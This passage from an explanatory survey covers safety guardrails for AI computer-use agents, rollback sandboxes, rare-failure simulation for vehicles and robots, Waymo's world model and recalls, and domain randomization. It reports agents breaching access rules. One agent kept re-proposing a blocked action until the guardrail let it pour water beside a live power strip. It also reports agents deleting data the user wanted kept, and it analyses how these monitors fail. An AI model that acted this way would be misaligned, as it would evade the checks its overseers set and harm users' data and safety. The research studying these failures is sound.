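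The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on these 44 tasks as 35 per cent. This appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks, since no whole number out of 44 gives 35 per cent. With SafePred, the agent completed 35 tasks in total, 24 of them short-term, which leaves 11 of the 44, or 25 per cent. Without a guardrail, it completed 10 of the 44. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed harms.

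In a separate test on recorded steps from WASP, SafePred correctly labelled 90.6 per cent of steps as safe or unsafe, compared with 89.5 per cent for HarmonyGuard. Because this gap is small, SafePred's larger advantage on whole tasks may come mostly from the advice it gives the agent.

The choice of world model affected usefulness more than safety. Across six models, the agent kept the rules in 92 to 99 per cent of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19 to 38 per cent. Smaller models without extra training often mistook reasonable exploration for danger. With SafePred-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on larger models' predictions, the agent kept the rules in 94 per cent of tasks and completed 23 per cent, compared with 22 per cent without a guardrail. SafePred-8B's training examples came from OS-Harm, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

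The main version of SafePred used almost twice as much text processing as the unguarded agent and took three times as long.

### Whether the predictions make agents safer

A test of the whole system can't show how much of the improvement comes from the predictions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the steps separately in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could consult a world model but were free to ignore it, and agents with a compulsory check that blocked actions if the predicted risk was too high. The table shows the results for digital office tasks with rules about access and confidential information. Each cell gives the safety score, then the completion score, both out of 100.

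| Agent | No predictions | Optional advice | Compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

The compulsory check made all four agents safer on these tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. But it lowered completion by several points for two of them and used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20 to 33 per cent for Gemini, but fell from 28 to 21 per cent for GLM and fell slightly for the other two.

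Optional advice was much less useful. Agents asked for it in 25 to 47 per cent of the office runs and usually changed their next action afterwards, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was at most 20 per cent. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as confirmation of what they had already decided. One agent prepared a compliance report, received a risk score of zero and filed the report, and the evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

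Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictions separately. Seven models read recorded runs up to a certain action and predicted whether that action, or a specific one up to five actions later, would break a rule. Overall accuracy often stayed high even when the models missed many of the risky actions, because most actions are harmless and a model that never gave a warning would usually be right. Several models missed considerably more of the risky actions when predicting further ahead.

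Prediction is difficult partly because the model has to guess what the agent will do next as well as how the computer will respond. A guardrail that checks every action can often wait to intervene until the agent attempts the risky one. But poor foresight matters more when the current action removes the last safe option, for example by deleting the only backup before a risky upgrade.

### What happened when the predictions were altered

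To find out whether agents used the content of the predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the compulsory check. In four versions they removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. The check kept its original judgement of whether the action was risky, so only the explanation changed. In a fifth version they reversed the judgement as well. They also tried replacing the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the agent's working environment. These are the main results for Qwen3.5-27B:

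| Feedback from the check | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Original prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Original judgement, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a sandbox run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was slightly safer with an unrelated explanation than with the real one, but it completed less of its work. Blocking actions can therefore improve safety even if the agent doesn't learn why they were dangerous. The predictions were still useful, because the decision to block depended on them. The effect of the explanation varied between agents. For Gemini, removing it, garbling it or replacing it with unrelated text lowered the scores for both safety and task completion.

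Reversing the judgement produced the highest safety score because the check then blocked the actions it had rated as safe, which are the great majority, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence of good predictions unless the agent also finishes its tasks. The experiment would have been more informative if it had included a check that blocked the same share of actions at random, which would show how much the accuracy of the judgement contributes.

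An agent that keeps submitting proposals also gives the check more chances to make a mistake, just as a wider search gives a planner more chances to run into errors in its model. In one household run, the check stopped the agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and issued an instruction to switch the strip off. The simulator didn't allow this, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the check put the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and let the agent pour, although the strip was still live.

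### Judging the action without predicting its consequences

A simpler guardrail only checks whether the proposed action is acceptable in the current situation. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested this approach by giving language models the user's instruction, the current screen and the next action, and having them label the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right on 79.9 per cent of 324 examples labelled by people.

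For a harder test, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took ordinary computer tasks and added something to the environment that the agent should leave alone. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browsing history that now also contains other entries. Clearing the whole history completes the task but destroys data the user wanted to keep. The best model had correctly labelled every action from the unmodified tasks, but it correctly labelled only half of the actions from the altered ones.

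They then ran an agent on 45 altered tasks with and without this guardrail. With the guardrail, the number of safe completions stayed at 28 and unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15. The guardrail corrected one unsafe run and halted two others, one unsafe and one that would have succeeded. Without the guardrail, the agent did worst on tasks where it could wrongly overwrite or delete something.

These figures can't be compared directly with SafePred's, because the tasks, agents and measures of safety differed. The methods also overlap. To label an action as unsafe, the OSGuard models had to predict that it would cause a harmful side effect, even though nobody asked them to write a forecast. In the deletion example, a guardrail of either kind would fail if it assumed that the variable was set.

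### Training agents for disturbances

Computers also behave unexpectedly when an agent's action is sensible. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 models choose and call software tools when something goes wrong. It tested them on 199 short tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each based on a documented fault in real software or on published research.

| What the disturbance affects | Example | Typical loss of accuracy |
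|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | Typing errors in the request | Under 5 points |
| The tools on offer | Two tools with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information for choosing between tools | Misleading descriptions of cost or speed | About 40 points |
| The response to a tool call | A timeout or server error | About 30 points |

Larger models were not reliably better. In one family, the loss from failed tool calls rose from 30 points for a model with 8 billion parameters to 40 points for one with 32 billion.

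Zhou and colleagues then borrowed domain randomization, a robotics technique that trains a system on many randomly varied conditions. They replaced the clean examples in an existing training set of 4,000 with disturbed ones covering the first three groups in the table, and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. Training on disturbed examples instead of clean ones raised the model's accuracy under disturbances from 40 to 46 per cent and left its accuracy on undisturbed tasks about the same. The loss from misleading descriptions fell from 45 to 33 points.

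The loss from failed tool calls also fell by about 27 per cent, from 31.5 to 23.1 points, even though the training data contained no such failures. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. The model trained on clean examples stopped without making another tool call in 380 cases, compared with about 240 for the new model.

Retrying is useful when a search times out, but it can be dangerous when an action has lasting effects. A payment may go through even though the confirmation never arrives, and an agent that tries again will pay twice. The benchmark gives full credit for repeating the correct call, even after an error that denies access, so it measures reliability more than safety. The tests also covered only single requests, and only one small model received the new training.

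### Running the action in a copy, or undoing it

Because software can be copied, an agent can often test an action instead of predicting its result. In the deletion example, it could try the command on a copy of the files, see that every run has disappeared, and discard the copy.

The copy has to include the state of running programs as well as the files. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that many agent systems undo only file edits, which leaves running programs out of step with the restored files. A trial can go wrong for a similar reason if the sandbox opens a new terminal window in which a start-up script sets the variable RUN. The trial then deletes only `test7`, but the real command, run in a window where RUN is not set, deletes everything.

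An agent can instead save the current state and then run the action for real. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's sandbox after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, it added about 1 per cent to the running time, while conventional full copies added 20 per cent. An earlier system, in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), added 14.5 per cent. A saved copy protects against a mistaken deletion better than a world model that is right most of the time, provided that the command can't delete the copy too.

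But restoring a copy doesn't always undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have permission to write it back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Even then, restoration can do harm. In the paper's tests, putting back a saved file also erased changes someone else had made in the meantime. A procedure that merged the two versions kept changes to separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

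Waghmare and Sufi also sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes of reversibility. They put 115 of the 203 tools that can change something into the class for effects that nobody can undo, such as disclosing information. These are rough judgements made with the help of AI. When one of the two later rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, also with AI suggestions, only 75 of the ratings matched the original ones.

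An agent can sometimes delay actions that have effects outside the computer. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps file changes and outgoing messages pending until the whole task is ready, and then either releases or cancels them together. This works for an email that can wait, but not if the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

Agents still need to predict consequences when a trial can't reveal the harm in time or when no realistic copy of the environment exists. If an agent tried the Python change in a sandbox, the project would work, and the damage would appear only if somebody also tested the other programs that depend on the old version. A company's payment system may be impossible to copy, and a sandbox can't include the real recipient of an email.

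Even a perfect trial doesn't settle whether the result is acceptable. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini's safety score rose from 72 with the original predictions to 82 with sandbox results. The sandbox results made little difference for the other two agents, and all three still committed violations. A trial of the deletion command can show that 40 folders disappeared, but the judge still has to work out from the user's request that 39 of them should have stayed.

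## Searching simulators for rare failures before deployment

Trying an action in a copy of the environment shows the action's effect in one situation. Before releasing an agent, developers also need to know how often it will fail across all the situations it may meet. They can run the finished policy in a simulator, randomize the weather, traffic and sensor noise for each run, and count the runs that end in disaster.

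Rare disasters make this very slow. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *n* runs contain about *np* failures, and the typical error in the estimated rate is about 1/√(*np*) of the true rate. Reducing the error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, or 100 million runs if one run in a million fails. If each run takes a second, one processor needs just over three years, and a thousand processors need 28 hours. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the developers have to start again after every change to the software.

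Importance sampling and splitting can estimate the same failure rate from far fewer runs. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure without estimating a rate.

### Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling alters the simulator so that failures become common, then gives each run a weight that undoes the alteration. Let *x* stand for everything random that happens in a run, *P*(*x*) for its probability in the original simulator and *Q*(*x*) for its probability in the altered one. The estimated failure rate is

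(1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*_*i*) *P*(*x*_*i*) / *Q*(*x*_*i*),

where *f* is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the cart on the loading platform falls only if the floor is wet and the brakes respond late. Each happens independently in 1 run in 1,000, so the cart falls once in a million runs. The developers change the simulator so that each happens in half of all runs.

| Conditions in the run | Original probability | Altered probability | Weight | Does the cart fall? |
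|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, prompt brakes | 99.8% | 25% | 3.99 | No |
| Wet floor, prompt brakes | 0.0999% | 25% | 0.004 | No |
| Dry floor, late brakes | 0.0999% | 25% | 0.004 | No |
| Wet floor, late brakes | 0.0001% | 25% | 0.000004 | Yes |

In 300 runs of the altered simulator, the cart falls about 75 times. Each fall counts as 4 millionths, so the falls add up to 300 millionths, and dividing by 300 runs gives a rate of one in a million. The typical error is 10 per cent, the same as for 100 million runs of the original simulator.

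The method works this well only if the alteration makes every important kind of failure more common. Suppose the cart also falls whenever its distance sensor fails, which happens in 1 run in 100,000, and the developers did not change that probability. The true rate is then 11 in a million. But there is a 99.7 per cent chance that the sensor fails in none of the 300 runs. The estimate then stays near one in a million, and the developers cannot tell from the results that it is 11 times too low. If the sensor does fail once, on a dry floor with prompt brakes, that run has a weight of about 4 and pushes the estimate above 1 per cent. The developers therefore need a fair idea of how the system fails before they start.

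Long runs cause another difficulty, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the alteration multiplies the weight by only 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the final weight is about 21,000. A few runs can then dominate the average and make the estimate unreliable.

### Splitting: multiplying the runs that approach failure

Splitting leaves the simulator's probabilities as they are. It saves the runs that come close to failure and continues each of them several times with fresh randomness. For the cart, closeness could be the braking margin, which is the distance to the edge minus the distance the cart needs to stop. The procedure is as follows:

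1. The developers choose a series of levels, such as margins of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 metres.
2. They start 1,000 runs and save the state of each run at the moment its margin falls to 5 metres. Say that 100 runs get that far.
3. They start 1,000 new runs from the saved states, about ten from each, and save the states in which the margin falls to 4 metres.
4. They repeat this down to a margin of zero, where the cart can no longer stop, and multiply the six fractions of runs that reached the next level.

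If each of the six fractions is one in ten, their product is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per level, the typical error is about 23 per cent in the ideal case, where all saved states at a level are equally dangerous. Reducing it to 10 per cent takes 5,400 runs per level, or 32,400 partial runs in all. That is many more than the 300 runs in the previous example, but the developers don't need to know beforehand which conditions cause falls.

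Splitting methods need a simulator that can restore a saved state, with enough randomness that runs continued from the same state turn out differently. Failures must also build up gradually. A sensor failure far from the edge happens without any earlier loss of margin, so the first 1,000 runs will probably contain none, and splitting has no such runs to copy. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van poses the same problem.

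### Adaptive stress testing: finding the likeliest route to failure

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), to look for near-collisions between simulated aircraft. The method turns the search for failures into a reinforcement learning problem in which an adversary controls the disturbances and the system under test responds as usual:

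1. At each step, the adversary chooses the disturbances, such as sensor noise or another vehicle's movement.
2. It receives the logarithm of their probability as its reward. This is close to zero for ordinary disturbances and strongly negative for unlikely ones.
3. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary pays a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the system escaped.
4. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances earn the highest total reward.

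Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. In the cart example, a wet floor together with late brakes has a probability of one in a million, whose natural logarithm is −13.8. A sensor failure has a probability of one in 100,000, whose logarithm is −11.5. The adversary therefore gets a higher reward for the sensor failure, which the importance sampling example missed, provided the developers included it among the disturbances. An uneventful run has a logarithm near zero, but the penalty of 1,000 for not making the cart fall puts its total reward far below that of either failure.

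The adversary's search doesn't estimate how often the system fails. The likeliest route to failure might have a probability of one in 100,000, while a million other routes have a probability of one in a billion each. Together, those other routes are 100 times as likely. The adversary may also miss the likeliest route, because a learning algorithm may converge on the first good one it finds. Its results are still useful for importance sampling, since they suggest which events the altered simulator should make more common.

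### Faster tests for automated vehicles

In the best-known application to cars, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around the car under test to perform dangerous manoeuvres, such as cutting in. They used importance weights to keep the estimated crash rate unbiased.

Such vehicles are hard to train with ordinary reinforcement learning because a neighbouring driver's actions could lead to a crash at only a few moments in traffic, and most of the training data is uninformative. Feng and colleagues removed the states that were not critical to safety and joined up the critical ones, so that the algorithm learned only from moments when a manoeuvre could matter. Because the surrounding vehicles otherwise drive normally, most steps leave the weight unchanged, which limits the problem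 of multiplying weights.

The researchers then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks while it responded to simulated traffic. The trained simulated vehicles made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, a test that needed 100 million ordinary runs would need 1,000 to 100,000. Using a real vehicle removes the need to simulate its brakes and steering, although the other drivers still come from a model. The test checks the car's perception only if the simulated vehicles also appear in its sensor data.

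Manoeuvres that expose one car's weaknesses may be harmless to another. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to testing environments that adapt to the vehicle. Tests also need to adapt after software updates, because a search tuned to the old version's failures can miss those of the new one.

Updates can create such failures. According to *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*, a 2026 column by the Chinese outlet 具身研习社, Feng and a team at the University of Michigan reported that year that training a driving model on some dangerous scenarios can make it less safe in others. They call this a seesaw effect and propose training on the most valuable failures instead of adding as many as possible. Because of this effect, a repaired system has to pass the old scenarios again as well as the ones that prompted the repair.

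### Why the estimate holds only for the simulator

All these methods reduce the error from running too few simulations, but not the error from differences between the simulator and the real world. If the cart's floor is wet in 1 of every 50 real runs but only 1 of every 1,000 simulated ones, the cart will fall 20 times as often as the simulator predicts, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

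Importance sampling makes this kind of mistake easy to examine. The developers can recalculate the weights of the same 300 runs for a wetter floor and get the new rate of 20 in a million without running new simulations. But they can only do this for conditions that the simulator includes.

Estimating the rate of rare failures requires a very accurate simulator. Suppose a simulator assigns a total probability of only one in 10,000 to the wrong runs. If its estimated failure rate is one in a million, the real rate could still be as high as 101 in a million. A very small estimated rate therefore needs evidence that the simulator represents rare events at least that accurately, which is hard to get for the same reasons that disasters are rare in training data.

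A search can also find failures that the real system could never have. The adversary in a stress test is a planner that searches for disasters instead of rewards, so it exploits the simulator's errors just as other planners do. It may find that two objects get stuck inside each other in a physics engine, or that a sequence of camera noise that no real camera produces hides a pedestrian. If such a glitch causes a crash in 1 run in 100,000 and genuine crashes occur in 1 in a million, ten of every eleven simulated crashes will come from the glitch.

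Other failures are possible, but no driver could prevent them. If a pedestrian steps out within the car's stopping distance, the test reveals little about how well the car brakes. Developers can use reachability calculations to set aside runs that begin when a collision is already unavoidable. They should keep the runs in which the car's own driving made the collision unavoidable, for example by going too fast past a row of parked vans.

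False failures waste engineers' time, and a car that trains on them may become too cautious. But engineers can check them by repeating the scene in a better simulator or on a test track. Failures that the simulator misses are worse, because the search gives engineers nothing to check.

### The Waymo World Model

Learned simulators could leave out fewer failures, because they can generate scenes that no engineer wrote down. In February, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, announced one called the Waymo World Model. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo trained it further to produce the data its cars use, including camera images and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

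Engineers can control the simulation in three ways. They can specify how the car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users. They can also describe a change in words, such as fog or snow. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. A more efficient version generates longer scenes, which otherwise take a lot of compute and tend to lose quality.

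Waymo's example scenes include a tornado, an elephant, a truck facing the wrong way and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture. A simulator trained only on Waymo's own driving records would have little or no data on most of these. But the announcement contained no benchmark results, such as how often a car behaved the same way in a generated scene as in the same scene on a real road.

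The demonstrations also leave two gaps in estimating risk. First, a scene that an engineer requests in words has no known probability in real traffic, so a set of such scenes can't give a failure rate. They can show that the car fails in a flood, but not how often it will meet one. Second, an image of a flooded street may not determine how deep the water is. The simulator can test whether the car notices the flood and stops, but if the car drives on, the outcome depends on the depth, which the model may have got wrong.

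Waymo uses closed-loop simulation, in which other vehicles react to the tested car, rather than relying on replays of recorded scenes. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) explains that the surrounding traffic in a replay ignores whatever the tested car does. An automated critic checks both the simulated and the real driving for undesirable behaviour. Any search for failures depends on a check like this, because a dangerous run that passes it counts as a success.

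### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars' driving software over flooded roads and, separately, over motorway construction zones, according to reports it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 driving systems. As a temporary measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict when and where the cars could drive. NHTSA noted that the company still had to describe the final remedy.

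Restrictions of this kind depend on predicting the flood before the car gets there. In May, a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the weather service had issued a flash flood warning, and several Waymo cars got stuck. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how one car, carrying a videographer for the newspaper, stopped in water three times during a single trip. In November, Waymo was still suspending service because of floods, this time during heavy rain in the San Francisco Bay Area (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026).

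Waymo's construction-zone recall covered 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven on 18 May in which cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software could fail to recognise the construction zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. By 29 June, every Waymo car capable of driverless operation had new software.

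The problem came back in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong based on Waymo's later filing, counts 11 cases between 1 October and 9 November in which cars entered closed freeway lanes. Three happened after Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo then issued another recall, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, said the company was still working on the remedy. According to Waymo, the closed-lane incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

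The recalls show that the ability to generate a type of scene does not establish that a car behaves safely in it. Waymo could generate a flooded street in February, and in April one of its cars drove into flood water that it had detected. None of this shows that the simulator caused the faults. Neither the flood report nor the summer construction report mentions simulation, and the cause field is blank in both.

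That detail also shows why generating the scene is only part of a test. The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so a test would have caught the fault only if it included a faster road and the judge counted slowing down and driving on as a failure. A flooding test in a quiet cul-de-sac under deep water is different from one on a 40 mph road with one flooded lane. The recall report doesn't make clear whether Waymo had simulated the second kind of road.

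The autumn incidents show that the June software did not fully fix the problem, though it may have helped. There were 13 listed events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but nobody can calculate whether the rate fell without knowing the number of motorway miles and closures in each period. 具身研习社 distinguishes perception failures, such as missing a closure sign, from planning failures, such as noticing a closure but giving it too little weight. A repaired car could pass every simulated perception test and still fail because of poor planning.

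A second November recall involved a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a police officer's hand signal but moved off and hit another vehicle after passing vehicles hid the officer. Tiền Phong reports that the software did not keep following the signal while the officer was out of sight. A simulated test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this error.

Real incidents can supply better tests. 具身研习社 describes World Engine, a system from a University of Hong Kong group working with Huawei and Tsinghua University. It finds dangerous moments in real driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variations. One construction-zone incident could become hundreds of tests with different speeds, cone positions and traffic. These variations test a repair more thoroughly than replaying the original incident, but the search begins only after the first real failure. For a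 disaster that must not happen even once, the search would have to start from a near miss.

### Testing robot policies in a video generator

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) compared a learned simulator's predictions with many real robot trials. They adapted Google's video generator Veo to respond to a robot's actions and to keep several camera views consistent. The policy under test sees generated images and chooses an action, Veo generates the images that follow, and the cycle repeats. Researchers can edit the first image to add unfamiliar objects or a new background, so they don't have to build each scene.

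"Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator" compares a simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The trials covered eight versions of Gemini Robotics, a model that controls robots, on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The paper reports that the simulator accurately predicted which versions would do better than others, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. It also predicted which kinds of change to the scene would hurt performance most. The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour, which is safer than provoking it on a real robot.

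A simulator that ranks versions correctly helps a developer choose between them, but its predicted failure rates can still be badly wrong. If it predicts failures in 1 and 2 per cent of attempts and the real rates are 10 and 20 per cent, it still ranks the two versions correctly. The number of real trials also limits what the comparison can show about rare failures. If 1,600 trials are divided evenly, each version gets 200. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 200 trials, so agreement between the simulator and the robot would be no evidence that the simulator predicts that failure.

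Choromanski and colleagues' result is more encouraging than that of Zhang and colleagues, whose learned simulators mostly understated the effects of small changes to a scene. But Choromanski and colleagues compared overall performance, while Zhang and colleagues selected the changes that mattered most. A search for rare failures needs a simulator that predicts the effects of such changes accurately, because the search concentrates on the conditions where success turns into failure.

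Developers can correct a simulator's estimate of a policy's overall failure rate with a small number of paired trials, in which the real robot and the simulated one start from the same situation. Suppose the policy fails in 12 per cent of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 paired trials, the simulated robot fails 12 times and the real one 9 times, and every real failure is also a simulated one. Subtracting the difference of 3 percentage points from the simulated rate gives a corrected rate of 9 per cent, with a typical error of about 1.7 points. The 100 real trials alone would give the same rate with an error of 2.9 points.

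The correction works only if the real robot fails often enough to show how the simulator is wrong. If a failure happens once in a million attempts, 100 paired trials will almost certainly contain no real example of it, and the corrected rate will be no more trustworthy than the simulator's. Developers who use simulated scores to choose among many policies also need to run new paired trials on the chosen policy, because the simulator probably overrates it.

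## From simulator to reality: domain randomization and its limits

A simulator's errors affect agents trained in it as well as agents tested in it. Many robots learn a policy entirely in simulation and then use it in the real world, a practice known as sim-to-real transfer. If the simulated cart has better brakes than the real one, the policy will brake too late on the real loading platform.

### Where simulators differ from real machines

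*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reality gap is made up of many separate errors, which can occur in any part of the system.

| Part of the system | What simulators often assume | What can happen on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Rigid parts, known mass and friction, a battery that never weakens | The robot overshoots, or its motors deliver too little force |
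| Contact | Objects touch at single points and friction follows a simple rule | A grasped object slips |
| Sensing | Clean images, or random noise of a constant size | The robot fails to recognise objects |
| Actuation | Motors respond at once and in proportion to the command | Movements become jerky, late or unstable |
| Communication | Messages arrive immediately and never get lost | The robot freezes, or falls back on a motion it never practised |

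Even a short braking delay can matter. The simulated cart needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If a command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the real brakes, the cart travels 2 metres before it begins to slow. A policy that brakes 10 metres from the edge then sends the cart over the edge at about 4.5 metres per second.

Safety measures can also widen the gap between simulator and reality. Engineers often put virtual walls around a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy has never trained with them. A safety filter can cause the same problem if the policy trained without it.

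Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's return in the simulator and its return in the real world. The simulation lemma bounds this difference. Nobody can remove the reality gap completely, but a policy can still perform well if it doesn't depend on the details that differ between the simulator and the real world. However, a small performance gap is not evidence of safety, because a cart that falls in one run in a hundred both in the simulator and on the platform may have a performance gap of zero.

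### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomization trains one policy on many versions of a simulator, in the hope that the real world will resemble one of them. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build a simulator and adjust it to match the real system roughly. They choose which parameters to vary, such as floor friction, the cart's mass and the delay before it brakes, and set a range for each.
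2. At the start of each episode, the computer draws a random value for every parameter. The values usually stay fixed until the episode ends.
3. The agent acts without being told the values, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher returns.
4. After many episodes, the engineers transfer the policy to the real machine, often without any further training.

If ξ stands for one set of parameter values and ν for the distribution they come from, the method looks for the policy

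π_DR = arg max over π of E_ξ∼ν [*J*_ξ(π)],

which has the highest return on average over all the variants.

Domain randomization has a precursor in evolutionary robotics. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with different amounts of random noise. The controllers transferred best to the real robot when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise.

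In 2017, Tobin and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, deliberately unrealistic textures, and it could then locate real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Two years later, OpenAI used randomized simulators to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. In tests with a difficult scramble, the real hand solved the cube in 20 per cent of attempts and got at least halfway in 60 per cent. This was remarkable for such a hard task, but a failure rate this high is acceptable only when failures do little harm, as when the hand drops a cube.

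Sim-to-real transfer has since produced robots that walk over rough ground and drones that beat human champions at racing. Aljalbout and colleagues still list contact, deformable objects and realistic camera images among the unsolved problems. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a study of a robot boat that collects floating waste, notes that even robust policies may fail on real hardware. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from October, warns that success under calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee success in untested environments. It recommends testing transfer in the real world and measuring errors in sensing, dynamics and actuation separately.

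### How an average can hide a disaster

Suppose engineers randomize the floor under the cart, and 1 per cent of the variants have ice. Policy A always stops in time except on ice, where it always goes over the edge. Policy B stops in time in 97 per cent of runs in every variant. The table compares their success rates over all variants and on each policy's worst variants.

| Variants included | Policy A | Policy B |
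|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 97% |
| Worst half | 98% | 97% |
| Worst 10% | 90% | 97% |
| Worst 1% | 0% | 97% |

Domain randomization maximises the average over all variants, so it chooses A. A method that maximises the average over the worst 1 per cent of variants, or over any worst share smaller than a third, would choose B.

A is safer than B when ice is rare. If the real floor is icy in a random 1 per cent of runs, A will fall once in 100 runs on average, and B three times. But engineers often have to guess the share of icy variants in a simulator, because they know that ice might occur but not how often. If the real floor is icy in more than 3 per cent of runs, A falls more often than B. In a cold store where the floor is always icy, A falls every time, while B still falls in only 3 per cent of runs.

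Success rates also count all failures equally. If B's failures are late deliveries and A's are falls, most people would prefer B, but A still has the higher success rate. Penalizing falls more heavily changes the choice only if the penalty for a fall is more than three times that for a late delivery. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly note that in real tests, two policies with the same success rate can differ greatly in robustness, and some of their failures may be critical.

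### Rare conditions and missing effects

Policy A fails on ice even though the simulator includes ice, because icy variants have too little weight in the average. Engineers can correct this by drawing icy variants more often or by training for the worst variants. If the real floor is more slippery than any in the simulator, they can widen the range of friction.

Domain randomization doesn't help if no parameter represents the dangerous effect. Suppose the simulator treats the cart and its load as a single solid block, but the real cart carries loose crates that slide forward and tip it over when it brakes hard. No value of floor friction will make the simulated crates slide. Adding more low-friction floors to the training could even make an accident more likely, because the policy may learn to brake as hard as it can.

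A parameter can sometimes stand in for an effect the simulator leaves out. If real brakes weaken as they heat up, a policy trained with permanently weak brakes may still stop in time, because it leaves a larger margin. But engineers can't count on this when they don't know which effect is missing.

Even a very accurate simulator can lead to a safety violation. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulated variant is as close to the real world as one likes, but the policy trained with domain randomization exceeds its safety limit in reality. If the limit on expected harm is 1.00, every variant might predict 0.99 for the most rewarding action when the true value is 1.01. The policy chooses that action however the engineers weight the variants. Training for the worst variant doesn't help either, since that variant also predicts 0.99. The engineers would have to lower the limit in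 training to allow for the simulator's error.

### What the theory guarantees

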